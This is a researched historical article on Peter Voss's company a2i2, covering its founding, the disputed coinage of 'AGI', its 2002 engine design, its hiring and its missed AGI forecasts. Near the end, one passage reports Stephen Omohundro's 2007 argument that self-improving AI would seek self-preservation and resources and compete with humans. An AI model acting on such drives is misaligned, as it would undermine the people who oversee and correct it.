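# Adaptive A.I. Inc. (a2i2): Peter Voss's early artificial general intelligence company

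## Peter Voss's earlier business and the founding of the company

Adaptive A.I. Inc., or a2i2, was a small private company in Los Angeles that set out to build and sell software with general intelligence. Peter Voss, an engineer who had run a business-software company in South Africa, started it in December 2001. Futurism's *AGI Innovations secures $4 Million in Funding to develop AGI* dates the company's first complete engine to 2008, and around then Voss launched a second company, Smart Action, to sell automated telephone calls that ran on the software. a2i2 is part of the history of AI because it made general intelligence a commercial goal when few firms did, and because Voss says he helped coin the term "artificial general intelligence", a claim others dispute.

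Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is software that can learn a wide range of knowledge and skills, while narrow AI is software that people build or tune for one task or domain. In an interview with Intel that Cybersecurity Inside (2024) released in March, Voss illustrated the difference with Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion in the 1990s. He argued that the intelligence in Deep Blue belonged to the engineers who worked out how to make a computer play chess, and that the machine could not have played checkers.

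Voss emphasizes the ability to learn, and this is the sense of AGI that matters for a2i2. In his view, a child who knows very little is still intelligent because it can learn and form concepts largely by itself, while a system with an enormous store of knowledge may lack that ability. Other definitions emphasize performance. *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?*, an explainer for IBM by Bergmann and Downie (2024), defines AGI as the stage at which a system can match or exceed human cognitive abilities across any task, and adds that researchers have not agreed on what would qualify. Attempts to measure AGI also tend to focus on performance. Fortune (2026) describes a framework by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and his colleagues that scores models in ten cognitive domains.

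### The business in South Africa

Voss comes from Germany and moved to South Africa at twelve. According to Lifeboat Foundation's *Peter Voss*, the fullest of several short biographies, he started as a production electrician on diesel generating sets, became a test engineer, and then designed large static inverters, which turn direct current into alternating current. In 1979 he founded Electronic Designs, which built custom microprocessor-controlled systems for industry. His next company was the Ohio Group, which supplied medium-sized businesses with complete, ready-to-run computer systems. Its big success was an enterprise resource planning package, software that firms use to manage accounts, purchasing, projects and supply chains together. The company went public in 1987 with a staff of 400. Voss sold it in 1992 and moved to the United States in 1995.

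Some of these dates conflict. Lifeboat Foundation and *About Peter Voss*, a biography from when he still ran a2i2, both say he took the company public in 1987 "after 13 years". That would put its start in 1974, five years before Electronic Designs existed. Danaylov (2014), in *Peter Voss [Part 2]*, the notes to a podcast interview, and The Atlas Society's *Peter Voss* both give seven years from start to listing.

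Seven years is the more likely figure. *About Peter Voss* puts the opening of the computer company a year after that of Electronic Designs, so in about 1980, and a listing seven years later would fall in 1987. Lifeboat Foundation puts three years between the two companies, which would leave only five before the listing. The 13 years probably cover Voss's whole time in the business, from 1979 to 1992 or from 1980 to 1993. The end date is uncertain too. Danaylov puts the sale in 1993 and writes that Voss sold his interest in the company, while the other biographies say he sold the company itself. Danaylov's wording is more plausible, since a listed company normally has other shareholders.

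All of these accounts seem to go back to Voss. The two biographies that mention the 13 years use nearly the same wording for the rest of that sentence, so the second doesn't corroborate the first. Danaylov and another interview, Emerj's *Commercial AGI is a Catch 22?*, both say the company was listed on the Johannesburg Stock Exchange. But none of the accounts cites a South African document, and web searches found no newspaper report or exchange record. This is only weak evidence against the story, because plenty of business news from the 1980s never went online. A prospectus or an exchange notice from 1987 would establish the date, and a prospectus would probably also give the number of staff.

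Voss has explained his next step in much the same way for years. He told Intel that he was proud of his company's software, but it struck him that software "really is quite dumb", with no common sense and no ability to reason or learn as people do. So he set out to study intelligence. Danaylov lists cognitive science, philosophy, the theory of knowledge, psychology, learning theory and computer science among the subjects Voss studied. Voss told Intel that this study took five years, while Emerj gives the figure as ten. Eight or nine years passed between the sale and December 2001, so the ten looks like that whole period rounded up, and the five may cover only the most concentrated part.

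Voss told Intel that his work had included a good deal of time in South Africa on a test of people's cognitive profiles, "not exactly an IQ test", designed to avoid the bias of tests that assume a Western background. He turned the test into a computer program, and concluded from the exercise that metacognition, the ability to monitor one's own thinking and pick the mental technique that suits a problem, predicts general intelligence better than any other single dimension. He gave Intel no data to support this, so the claim is more useful for understanding how he came to think about intelligence than as evidence about intelligence itself.

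### The announcements of December 2001

In *Adaptive Intelligence Inc*, a message to the Extropians mailing list on 10 December 2001, Voss (2001) announced that he had started a company "tentatively called" by that name. He meant to build and sell a "general intelligence software engine" that would be effective and "probably also the first". He was looking for staff, partners, investors and good technical or business advice. The open jobs included programming posts at every level from trainee up. Applicants had to be bright and highly motivated, but they needed no experience in AI because the project covered "totally new territory". Voss said that equity options, part-time hours and working from home were possible. He offered the business plan on request, but the message itself included no account of the technology, no product and no sum of money.

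Extropianism is a philosophy, first set out by Max More, that expects science and technology to extend human life and ability, perhaps without limit. The Extropians were a natural audience for Voss, whose biographies describe extropianism as the transhumanist philosophy closest to his own interests and list an essay by him titled *Extropy NOW!* Others on the Extropians' mailing list became well known for their writing on the risks of advanced AI. Yudkowsky (1997) posted *Re: Goo prophylaxis* in an August 1997 thread about whether the first country to master nanotechnology would come to rule the world. The thread also included a quotation from Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who later wrote *Superintelligence*.

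Working programmers also read such lists, and they were the people Voss needed first. Ust (2001) replied within two hours in *Re: Adaptive Intelligence Inc*. He worked in software quality assurance and wanted a low-level programming job, mainly for the experience. A much more senior engineer, samantha, also replied in *Re: Adaptive Intelligence Inc*, offering a resume with a long list of programming languages and "a strong lay interest" in AI. Both fitted the advertisement, which asked for ability rather than a background in the field. The header of the message Ust quoted shows that Voss had also sent his announcement to SL4, a smaller list for people who took the prospect of superhuman intelligence seriously.

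Others in this circle had similar projects. An undated message headed *RE: rambling question on AI* quotes a writer from the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that hoped to build a "seed AI", a system that starts with a few abilities and learns enough to improve its own design. The writer argued against making products along the way, because a team would have to build something less than a general intelligence, and much of that work would not help it reach the real goal. A nonprofit could skip such products without having to persuade venture capitalists. Voss, who was advertising for investors, certainly had this problem. The writer allowed that Voss and Ben Goertzel, another AI researcher with companies of his own, might have different goals and so different plans.

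Thirteen days after the first announcement, Voss (2001), in *Artificial General Intelligence Workshops*, used a new name for the company, "Adaptive Artificial Intelligence Inc", and announced one-day introductory workshops in San Diego on 29 December, Los Angeles on 5 January and the San Francisco Bay Area on 19 January. They would cover the company's "AGI model (artificial general intelligence)" and its business plans, with time for questions and criticism. He again invited potential partners, employees and investors, and this time also anyone bright with a passion for the subject. The next day Lorrey (2001), in *Re: Artificial General Intelligence Workshops*, asked whether Voss would webcast any of the workshops.

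The abbreviation a2i2 comes from the initials of the company's second name, two As and two Is. Voss was using "Adaptive AI Inc (a2i2)" by 13 December 2002, in *Seeking additional team members for AGI project* (Voss, 2002). Both the long and short forms remained in use, and *About Peter Voss* includes both in its first few lines.

Voss's first announcement is good evidence that he had started the company by 10 December 2001, though on 23 December he still described it as in "incubation". Lifeboat Foundation dates his time as chief executive from 2002. Its biography of an employee, *Justin Corwin*, gives December 2001 as the founding date, but it repeats the announcement's wording about an effective and probably first engine, so it is likely to be the company's own text. The certificate of incorporation would show when a2i2 became a legal entity.

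### Who coined "AGI"

By the end of the 1990s, some researchers wanted a new name for the old ambition of building thinking machines. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American in *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* that the term AGI caught on among people frustrated with a narrowing field and with projects such as Deep Blue. Voss told Intel that the term originated when he and a few others who shared the original ambition decided to write a book together, and he, Goertzel and Shane Legg settled on the title in 2002. Legg, who also worked with a2i2, later co-founded DeepMind.

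Goertzel edited the book with Cassio Pennachin, and his first account of the term's origin leaves Voss out. Goertzel (2011) writes in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that the book's working title was "Real AI", which he thought too controversial. In 2002 "or so" he emailed friends for something better, and Legg came up with "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel did not love it, but he liked the alternatives less. "Strong AI", which the futurist Ray Kurzweil used, had "weak AI" as its opposite, which seemed a needless insult to the people who had built existing systems. Philosophers also used "strong AI" for the thesis that a machine which behaves as if it had a mind really has one. The new phrase had the advantage of recalling the "g factor", the general ability that IQ tests are supposed to measure.

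Nine years later, Goertzel was less sure who deserved the credit. In AI Podcast Clips' *Origin of the term AGI (Ben Goertzel)*, a segment of the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Ben Goertzel* (2020), he dated the start of the book to "around 2001 or two" and thought either Legg or Voss had proposed the phrase in a private email discussion. Pei Wang, another contributor, preferred "general artificial intelligence". Goertzel added that Legg and Voss might each believe himself the inventor. Goertzel had received the suggestions himself, but he was speaking from memory almost two decades later, and it is hard to say whether he had remembered something new or had grown less certain.

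Mark Gubrud used the phrase before any of them, in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper for a conference on molecular nanotechnology. The paper is about arms races and treats artificial intelligence as a second technology that could upset the balance between military powers. Gubrud defined "advanced artificial general intelligence" as AI at least as complex and as fast as the human brain. Such systems could "acquire, manipulate and reason with general knowledge" and replace human intelligence in almost any part of industrial or military work. They did not have to be conscious or resemble the brain. This definition is close to later usage. Goertzel readily accepts that Gubrud was earlier, and says he heard of the paper only some years after choosing the title. The Extropians were discussing nanotechnology and military power that same year, so the phrase could have reached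 Voss or Legg by some forgotten route, but there is no sign that it did.

Voss's workshop announcement belongs between Gubrud's paper and the book. It shows that he was using both the phrase and the abbreviation in public on 23 December 2001. The date is secure: Lorrey's reply of the following day quotes the sentence, and the archive's software generated its copy of the page in November 2002, long before anyone had much reason to argue over the word. So 2002 is too late for the coinage, although Voss gave that year to Intel and MPCR Lab's *Principles of AGI with Peter Voss* repeated it in 2025. The date of 2001 in the Lifeboat Foundation and Atlas Society biographies fits better. The announcement also came years before the book, in whose preface Goertzel and Pennachin (2007), in *Artificial general intelligence*, wrote that the body of research had no name until they christened it there.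 (Goertzel and Voss both remember the book as appearing in 2005.)

Either Legg or Voss may have suggested the phrase. If the email discussion took place in late 2001, as Goertzel's later dating allows, Voss may have taken the term from Legg and put it straight into his advertisement. He may also have been using it already and brought it to the discussion himself. On 10 December he had written only of a "general intelligence software engine", which is consistent with his picking up the full phrase in the next two weeks, but one short job notice is weak evidence for that. The private emails and their dates would settle the question.

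## What the 2002 design paper says the company was building

Eight months after his first job advertisement, Voss (2002) described the technology behind the advertisements in *Essentials of general intelligence*. The essay set out a theory of general intelligence, a design that followed from it, and a prototype that a2i2 was building. Ray Kurzweil's website posted it on 22 August as a chapter of a forthcoming book, *Real AI: New Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*. So that summer the new phrase was only in the subtitle, and the main title was still the one Goertzel thought too controversial. Voss mostly confined the essay to abilities at roughly the level of an animal. He left out some details of the algorithms because they were the company's property, so a reader can follow the design in outline but couldn't rebuild it.

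In the essay Voss already considered learning more important than stored knowledge. He wanted a system that would select data relevant to its current goals and keep adjusting as its goals and surroundings changed. He also had a commercial reason, since firms had to engineer most AI products separately for each use, which was slow and expensive, and the products tended to fail when conditions changed. a2i2 would build one engine, fit it with different inputs and outputs for each market, and let customers train it.

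### How the engine works

The engine has three parts. The cognitive core stores everything the system learns. The control and interface logic runs the core's processing cycle, adjusts its settings and passes data in and out. Probes are pluggable modules through which the engine senses or acts. They can take in images, sound, keystrokes or database contents, and can also operate controls.

In a simulated room, for example, a visual probe measures features of a ball, such as its color, size and speed, and turns each into a number. The core compares this list of numbers, called a vector, with its stored patterns. Exact matches would be rare, so the core uses fuzzy matching, in which each stored pattern has a tolerance for how far a new input can differ from it and still count as the same thing. The core can return the single best match or a group of similar patterns, and it can complete a pattern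 from a partial view.

Voss adapted the method from lazy learning, in which a program keeps its examples and generalizes only when a new case arrives. Such a program can use a new example at once, but near-duplicates soon fill its memory. a2i2 addressed this with "nudging". When an input falls within the tolerance of a stored pattern, the engine merges the two and keeps some statistics. It also deletes patterns that turn out not to matter. Voss gives no formula for the merging, but he says that growing neural gas, which Bernd Fritzke published in 1995, inspired the way the network organizes itself. a2i2's rule was probably similar to Fritzke's, in which the nearest stored point moves a fixed fraction of the way toward each new input. If that fraction were one twentieth, a new reading of 12 would move a stored size of 10 to 10.1.

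All the patterns belong to one network of nodes and links, which becomes denser or sparser as the data and the engine's goals require. A link can record that two things happened together or in sequence, were close in space, or came through the same sense. The design has no separate database of facts and no separate program for each learned skill.

The links also allow priming. When the engine recognizes one pattern, some activation spreads to linked patterns, making them easier to recognize. After the engine has identified a kitchen, for example, an ambiguous round object is more likely to match a plate than a wheel. If activation is strong and sensory input is low, the engine may "recognize" a stored pattern spontaneously. Activation fades with time, and the patterns still active serve as short-term memory.

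Actions are patterns in the same network. Developers can script them in advance, or the engine can acquire them from a teacher or by random exploration. The engine then links an action to a stimulus or a whole context, and reinforcement strengthens or weakens the link. Some actions affect the outside world. Others change where a probe is pointed and how much detail it picks up, or alter internal settings such as the learning rate. A "system probe" lets the engine monitor its internal states, which Voss calls a form of metacognition, though it is much more modest than the human ability that had impressed him in his work on cognitive testing.

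### What ran in 2002 and what Voss planned

The development plan had five stages. a2i2 would write a software framework, then the memory core and its interfaces, then the individual cognitive components. It would then integrate the components into low-level cognition, and finally add more functions. Voss doesn't say which stage the team had reached, but he writes about the test tools in the present tense and calls testing the components together "a key milestone", so the team was probably near the integration stage.

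Voss's only performance figures concern speed and capacity. The team had written the engine in C# on Microsoft's .NET framework, and prototypes ran acceptably on one ordinary PC with a 2 GHz processor and 512 MB of memory. Even without tuning, the software could process several complex patterns a second against a store of well over a million features. If these figures are right, the memory core worked in some form, but they don't measure how well the engine learned. Voss doesn't give the number of features in a pattern, so readers can't work out how many different things the engine could hold in memory.

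To assess learning, Voss proposed sample tests in two-dimensional virtual worlds. The Adaptive Security Monitor shows the design best. The engine watches a simulated factory or office through video monitors and alarm panels. It must output green for normal conditions, yellow for a minor or known disturbance, and red for a major or unknown one. It first learns what normal looks like by scanning the scene at different levels of detail. A trainer then shows it samples of yellow conditions, some in high resolution. The trainer shows it no samples of red, because red covers everything else, including events nobody has thought of. In operation the engine scans at low resolution, and it must learn to switch to a higher resolution when something looks abnormal, before choosing between yellow and red. If the building changes, or the engine moves to a different one, exposure to the new scene should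 be enough to retrain it.

The test requires the engine to learn the rule for looking closer as an action, even though a programmer could write that rule in a line or two. If the tolerances are too tight, a shadow will set off a red alarm, and if they are too loose, an intruder may pass for part of the scene. Nudging adds another risk, since a slow enough change could merge into the stored picture of normal without raising an alarm. Voss doesn't discuss these errors, set a pass mark or report an error rate.

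In the Sight Assistant test, the engine moves a virtual eye on spoken command and names at least a hundred objects, while a trainer adds new names. In the Maze Explorer test, it steers a figure through a world of moving and fixed objects to find hidden rewards, and has to learn which objects help or hinder the search.

Voss concedes that other programs had done such tasks many times, but he sees novelty in doing them all without task-specific programming. He refers to "the achievement of these various tasks", which suggests that the engine had already passed the tests. But he introduces them as near-term research and lists what the system "must" do, so they are better read as specifications. To support his claim of novelty, a2i2 would have had to run the same unmodified engine on all three tests and publish the scores.

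Deduction, language and the formation of abstract concepts were further off. In Boom Room's 2026 interview *The Man Who Named AGI Says We're Doing AI Wrong*, Voss says that the first prototype of the early 2000s already had incremental learning, abstraction and metacognition. That overstates what the company had in August 2002, when Voss still listed abstract concepts as future work. It may be truer of a version from a year or two later.

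Goertzel and Pennachin's book finally came out on 30 November 2006, with a 2007 copyright date. Voss's chapter takes up 27 pages, and its conclusion repeats the 2002 one almost word for word. He changed "we believe" to "I believe", but he still expects practical AGI "in the foreseeable future", and the conclusion includes no test scores. He revised the chapter a little, since the reference list gains two titles and loses one. After four years of work at a2i2, he should have had something to add to the conclusion if the results were good and he was willing to publish them.

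*Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, the survey of the field by the book's editors, Pennachin and Goertzel, also mentions no results from a2i2. They write that none of the book's approaches had yet been very successful as AGI. They class Voss's system loosely with the neural-network projects and consider it unique in having a complete architecture aimed directly at AGI. In their view, the integration was new, though many of the learning algorithms were not. They also describe the team as building increasingly complex "virtual primates" that could perceive the sights and sounds of Microsoft Windows and perform simple actions there. The 2002 essay has no such environment, so a2i2 had probably changed or extended its training world since then. Pennachin and Goertzel knew the project well and were developing a rival system. They don't say that they tested the engine,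 so their chapter gives an outside view of the design but doesn't confirm that it worked.

### The choices behind the design

Voss wanted to reach the learning ability of a higher primate or a young child before he attempted language. He argued that the step from animal to human thought needs only modest changes in structure, citing how closely related humans and other primates are and how recently they diverged. Abstract thought, language and logic would then be elaborations of the same pattern processing. He admitted that this was controversial. If he was right, starting with language or formal logic was a mistake, and he called such work "a costly sideshow" at this stage. He thought robotics could wait too, because Helen Keller and Stephen Hawking had shown that a powerful mind can manage with very limited senses or movement.

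He also preferred to engineer the functions of a mind deliberately. Voss objected to some researchers' hope of evolving intelligence by breeding programs and keeping the best, because nobody had a single measure of general intelligence to select them with. Evolved programs are also hard to understand and repair. He saw no need to copy the brain either, since people learned to build planes without reverse-engineering birds.

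His third choice concerned how the system learns. Back-propagation, the main training method for neural networks, compares a network's output with the desired output, works backward to find how much each connection contributed to the error, and adjusts the connections accordingly. Developers usually repeat this over a large set of examples before using the network. Voss considered the method powerful but poorly suited to a system that has to keep learning from one new experience at a time.

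These choices explain why Voss, in a section he wrote with Legg, criticized two better-known projects. Cyc, led by Douglas Lenat, was an attempt to give a computer common sense by entering millions of facts by hand. Voss and Legg doubted that facts about cats and dogs could mean much to a computer that had never encountered an animal, a difficulty known as the symbol grounding problem. They thought Goertzel's Novamente was closer to a2i2 because it also aimed at general intelligence. But it combined a network with high-level logic, and they expected the logic to bring back the problem of meanings that come from the programmer instead of experience.

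Pennachin and Goertzel largely agree about Cyc, which they think contains only a small part of the knowledge a mind needs. They defend Novamente well, arguing that the line between logical and non-logical systems is blurry and that it matters more whether a system gets its knowledge from experience or from experts who type it in. A logic-based system can form its own propositions from experience, and they had designed Novamente to do so. If it could, the objection would mostly not apply to it. But Novamente was only about a quarter built, so neither side had results that could settle the matter.

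### Why so few people pursued AGI

Voss explains why almost nobody else was taking a route he considered promising. His short answer is that 80% of people working in AI don't believe in general intelligence, only in a large collection of specific skills. Of the rest, 80% think human-level AI is impossible or very far off. Of those who remain, 80% work on narrow projects for commercial or academic reasons, and 80% of the last group have a poor conceptual framework. That leaves 0.16% of the field, or 16 people in every 10,000.

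Voss calls this a caricature with "more than a grain of truth." He had no survey to support the numbers, and the last cut removes people for disagreeing with him about theory. The third cut is the most persuasive, because narrow projects did produce results sooner and were easier to fund.

In a later version of the argument, *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet*, Voss and Jovanović (2023) put more of the blame on the success of statistical AI and on incentives. Academics need to publish, and companies need impressive demonstrations to raise money. Both compete on existing benchmarks, where an early general system would do badly. In 2026 Voss acknowledged to Boom Room that the big laboratories all said they were working toward AGI, though he thought hardly any of them really were. Disbelief in the goal, which accounted for the first two cuts in 2002, no longer explains much.

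In the 2002 essay, Voss also warns that even a project with a sound theory can go astray, and that "commercial considerations" sometimes "hijack a project's direction". To prevent this, he recommended a clear plan of the steps to human-level intelligence. At the time he headed a company that needed investors, and a2i2 later turned its engine into a telephone product.

Voss and Jovanović call a related danger the "Narrow AI Trap". Under pressure for quick results, developers solve the problem with their own intelligence instead of building a system that could solve it. In *The Secret is Out*, Voss says his current company, Aigo, walked into the trap "with eyes wide open" when, some time after 2019, it added many hand-written rules to its software to make it work in call centers. In the process, the software lost important parts of its original design. Voss and Jovanović (2023) report in *Concepts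 is All You Need* that the early prototypes had several simulated senses, while the commercial versions concentrated on speech and text. By 2023 the software no longer handled images or other senses and had lost its built-in support for low-level vectors, which had been central to the 2002 engine.

### Language models and Voss's reply

The most capable AI systems of 2026 use the method that a2i2 avoided. A large language model is a neural network that developers train by back-propagation, on trillions of words, to predict what comes next in a text. Voss told Boom Room that such models are amazing, and that nobody had expected scale and a few adjustments to make them perform this well.

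Voss's idea that language should come late has fared badly. Language models started with text, and they can now handle tasks similar to those he set for an animal-level system. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) gives results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which the software explores unfamiliar environments, works out the goal and plans its actions without written instructions. The Maze Explorer would have made similar demands. Astra scored 62.7% with the organizers' standard setup and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between requests. It also needed fewer actions than the median human.

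Voss has a better record on hand-coded knowledge. Language models get their knowledge from data, as he said a general system should, rather than from people entering facts, as they did for Cyc. But he also expected designers to work out the components of a mind and build them in. In his 2019 essay *The bitter lesson*, Richard Sutton argues that general methods that exploit more computing power have repeatedly beaten systems built around researchers' ideas of how thinking works. The success of language models fits his argument well. However, it is hard to tell how these models reach their answers, a fault Voss also found in evolved programs.

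Voss accepts little of this as progress toward AGI, which for him requires a system that learns by itself, step by step, while it works. In *LLMs are not the Path to AGI*, he points out that a language model is "read-only" once it is in use, and that changing it takes another long and expensive round of training. Developers can put new material into the model's context window, the text it can take into account at one time, or have it look things up in an outside store, but neither changes the model itself. Partial retraining can make it lose abilities it already had, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. In the interview with Boom Room, he adds that a child learns language from a few million words, and he borrows AI researcher Yann LeCun's description of language models as an "off-ramp" on the way to AGI.

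The limitation is real, but it doesn't show that language models can't lead to AGI. Astra worked out unfamiliar environments without retraining by keeping track of what it had found. It scored higher when its reasoning was preserved, which suggests that temporary memory can achieve much of what Voss wants from permanent learning. This test doesn't answer the harder question of whether temporary memory could support months of learning in a job.

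Some of his other arguments are weaker. He calculates that a system with 95% accuracy at each step will get through eight steps only 66% of the time. The arithmetic is correct, but the result holds only if the system never corrects a mistake. He also contrasts the brain's 20 watts with the 20 gigawatts of AI data centers, although the data centers serve a great many users rather than one person.

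In August 2023, Voss and Jovanović gave 419 simple statements to Aigo's system, GPT-4 and Claude 2, and then asked 737 questions about them. Aigo's system scored 88.89%, Claude 2 scored 35.33%, and GPT-4 scored less than 1%. GPT-4 may have scored so low because its context window held only 8,000 tokens, or pieces of words, and the statements and questions together probably didn't fit. Claude 2's window held 100,000, so its low score is better evidence for Voss's view. But Aigo designed and graded the test, and both rival models are now out of date.

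Since late 2024 Voss has returned to something close to the 2002 plan. In *The Secret is Out* he says Aigo has removed the hand-written rules, restored vision and started teaching the system as one would teach a child, still with "No backprop". Unlike in the 2002 plan, language now comes near the start of training. He puts the system's language and reasoning at roughly the level of a three- or four-year-old, but gives no scores. A result on ARC-AGI-3 would allow a direct comparison with language models.

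## Staff, pay and forecasts in job notices and talks

On 13 December 2002, four months after *Essentials of general intelligence* appeared, Voss wrote that development had reached the point where a2i2 needed "one or two" full-time people in Los Angeles to design, implement and analyze training and testing tasks for its AGI system. He didn't name the tasks, but they were probably similar to the Maze Explorer and the Adaptive Security Monitor. If a2i2 still needed someone to design such tasks in December, its engine probably hadn't passed a full set of them by August.

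Voss offered full-time, local jobs paid mostly in "equity and satisfaction", with "only a small cash component". A year earlier, when he first appealed for staff and investors, equity was only a possibility, as were part-time hours and working from home. a2i2 was probably short of cash, though some founders prefer to pay in shares even when they have cash, because the offer attracts people who believe in the project. Either way, shares in a private company are worth something to an employee only if somebody eventually buys them, so a recruit had to believe that a2i2 would succeed.

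Voss gave an hour-long progress report at a bookshop in Santa Monica in July 2004. Voss (2004), in *This Friday*, forwarded the invitation, which was written by the futurist John Smart. Smart wrote that the project was in Marina del Rey, on the Los Angeles coast, and had involved "a team of developers since 2001", without saying how many. Voss was to cover what a2i2 had accomplished and what it planned next. He recommended the 2002 essay for further reading, so he probably had no newer paper to offer. Slides or notes from the talk would be better evidence of the engine's abilities in mid-2004 than anything in the job notices.

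### The 2005 move to full-scale development

On 14 April 2005, Dienes (2005), in *Job*, advertised on the SL4 mailing list for a chief technical officer, a "key partner" who would work closely with Voss and hire and manage a team of "up to 20-30 engineers/ scientists". Dienes wrote that a2i2 had spent more than three years on a proof-of-concept engine, had recently moved from research and prototyping to full-scale development, and was now carrying out a multi-year plan to build an engine it could commercialize.

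The technical target was also higher than in 2002, when Voss had mostly confined himself to animal-level abilities. The new engine was to have "high-level cognitive/ learning ability". It would learn and understand new information, adapt to unforeseen situations, and solve problems. a2i2 would build commercial products on top of it without designing the engine for any one of them, which fits Voss's warning in the essay about commercial considerations taking over a project.

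In its biography of Justin Corwin, the Lifeboat Foundation gives the same year for the change and describes the company as being in an "intense engineering/development phase geared towards commercialization". This is weak corroboration, because the company probably supplied the text, but a2i2 had little reason to misstate the year it changed its priorities. Neither account shows that the research had succeeded. Dienes calls the result of the first three years a proof of concept but doesn't name any test it had passed.

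The advertisement also doesn't show that a2i2 ever had 20 or 30 engineers. A job notice is good evidence of what an employer wanted and, if it covers pay, what the employer was willing to offer. But companies withdraw vacancies, fail to fill them, or run out of money first. Two programmers answered Voss's first advertisement in 2001, but it isn't clear that he hired either of them. It is also unclear whether he hired the one or two testers sought in 2002 or the chief technical officer. A dated staff page or payroll record would settle the size of the company, but none has been found.

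A team of that size would have needed a different kind of funding. At an assumed salary of $80,000, 25 engineers would cost $2 million a year before rent and equipment. That is hard to reconcile with the terms of 2002, unless a2i2 had found new money or expected its recruits to accept shares as well. Dienes mentions neither pay nor investors. No early investor's name is on record, nor is any sum for these years, although a figure of $10 million appeared in 2010.

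### Corwin, Dienes and Legg

Corwin is the best-documented employee. He was a programmer and "AI psychologist" who worked mainly on the cognitive side of the system's behavior. He was self-taught, with a focus on educational psychology, decision theory, cognitive science and knowledge representation. Voss had advertised for this sort of recruit in 2001, when he asked for ability rather than experience in AI. The job also makes sense for an engine that was supposed to learn from a trainer, since someone has to decide what to teach it and work out why it has learned the wrong thing. Corwin also knew C#, the language the team had used for the 2002 prototype.

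Much less is known about Tas Dienes. He posted the 2005 notice from a personal email address and didn't give a job title. He may have been an employee, an investor or a friend helping with recruitment.

Shane Legg, the DeepMind co-founder who had joined Voss in criticizing Cyc and Novamente, is the best known of the three. Biographies of Legg mention a "big data firm Adaptive Intelligence", which doesn't sound much like a2i2. But Stackforce's *Shane Legg*, a career history on a recruitment site, lists him as a senior software engineer at "Adaptive intelligence inc." from January to October 2002, in Wellington, New Zealand.

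This was very probably Voss's company. Voss used the name "Adaptive Intelligence Inc" in his announcement of 10 December 2001, and Legg's job began the next month. Voss had changed the name by then, but someone who had answered the original announcement could easily have kept using the old one. Voss had also offered remote work, which would explain how Legg could do the job from Wellington. The essay Legg helped to write came out in August 2002, while he held the post. The main difficulty is the description "big data", but the term was not in wide use in 2002, so a later writer may have guessed the firm's business from its name. Stackforce doesn't mention Voss or Los Angeles, and a plain statement from Voss or Legg would remove the remaining doubt.

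If the identification is right, Legg stayed for about nine months and left two months before Voss advertised for full-time people in Los Angeles. Voss may have decided that he needed his team in one place, though Legg may have wanted to go back to university. Legg started a doctorate in Switzerland in April 2003. His thesis proposed a formal definition of machine intelligence, which addressed a problem that the a2i2 project had run into. Voss had objected in the essay that nobody had a single measure of general intelligence.

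He had previously worked at Webmind, Goertzel's earlier AI company, from 1999 to 2001, so the criticism of Novamente came partly from someone who had worked for its designer. Hiring him also gave a2i2, at least briefly, one of the few engineers with experience building a system aimed at general intelligence.

### Dates for AGI

In the 2002 essay, Voss said that current hardware and software were adequate for building AGI, given the right design, but he set no date beyond the "foreseeable future". *Implications of Adaptive Artificial General Intelligence, for Legal Rights and Obligations* (Voss, 2006) was much more definite. Voss adapted the article from a lecture he gave in Florida on 10 December 2005, four years to the day after he announced the company. The lecture was part of a colloquium on the law of "transhuman persons" held by the Terasem Movement, a transhumanist organization.

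Voss said he was convinced that AGI would arrive in less than ten years, and that his own company projected three to six. By this he meant a system that had reached a "ready-to-learn" stage, which he equated with seed AI. Some people thought such a system would improve itself so fast that it would transform the world within a day, while others expected the process to take decades. Voss expected a "firm take-off" lasting months. He thought the time needed to improve hardware and redesign the system would slow it somewhat, but that it would still move much faster than the law or society could adapt.

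His main reason for the short timescale was that "the pieces of the puzzle" already existed and no fundamental technology remained to be invented. He said nobody had put them together because very few people were trying. The field had avoided the problem partly because researchers had been too ambitious about fifty years earlier, when they thought they could solve it in five or ten years. That history should have made Voss more cautious about his own forecast, which covered almost the same span. The early researchers had far weaker computers and knew less about intelligence, but that only shows that his chances were better than theirs.

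The argument about the pieces also leaves out integration, the hardest part of the work. Voss himself theorized that general intelligence depends on a limited number of highly integrated components. Even if every component existed in 2005, nobody had shown how long it would take to make them work together. a2i2 had spent more than three years reaching a proof of concept and had just begun a multi-year development plan. The projection of three to six years may well have been the length of that plan, which assumed that the company could hire the people it wanted.

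Voss repeated the forecast in September 2007 at the Singularity Institute's Singularity Summit in San Francisco, which drew about 600 people. Bailey (2007), in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*, reports that Voss expected AIs to arrive "almost certainly" within ten years and quite likely within five. Kurzweil, famous for his optimism, told the same audience only that they would arrive before 2030. In an interview of about 2010, Voss again forecast AGI within a decade, this time if there was enough funding.

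| When Voss made the forecast | Forecast | When AGI was due |
|---|---|---|
| December 2005 | Three to six years (the company's projection) | December 2008 to December 2011 |
| December 2005 | Less than ten years | Before December 2015 |
| September 2007 | "Quite likely" in less than five years | Before September 2012 |
| September 2007 | "Almost certainly" in less than ten years | Before September 2017 |
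| About 2010 | Within a decade, given enough funding | By about 2020 |

The first two talks were 21 months apart, and the ten-year limit moved back by the same amount. The two limits are compatible, since anything due before 2015 is also due before 2017. But if a2i2 had been making measurable progress toward its goal, one would expect the limit to have come closer. The shorter estimate did fall slightly, from at most six years to probably less than five.

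Voss also expected AGI to be benign. He argued that it would have no agenda of its own unless people designed one into it, and that virtues such as honesty and integrity are by-products of rationality. Bailey reports that the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro drew nearly the opposite conclusion at the 2007 summit. Omohundro argued that ultra-rational, self-improving systems would seek to preserve themselves and acquire resources, and could become dangerous competitors to humans.

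### How well the forecasts held up

All of these deadlines passed without AGI, and in 2023 Voss himself co-wrote an article on why it did not yet exist. The best support for the company's projection is that Futurism dates its first complete AGI engine to 2008, at the very start of the window or just before it. But Voss had said that a ready-to-learn system would go far beyond human abilities within months, and the company instead turned to commercial work while its AGI research "essentially halted". Either the 2008 engine had not reached the stage he had predicted, or he was wrong about what would follow.

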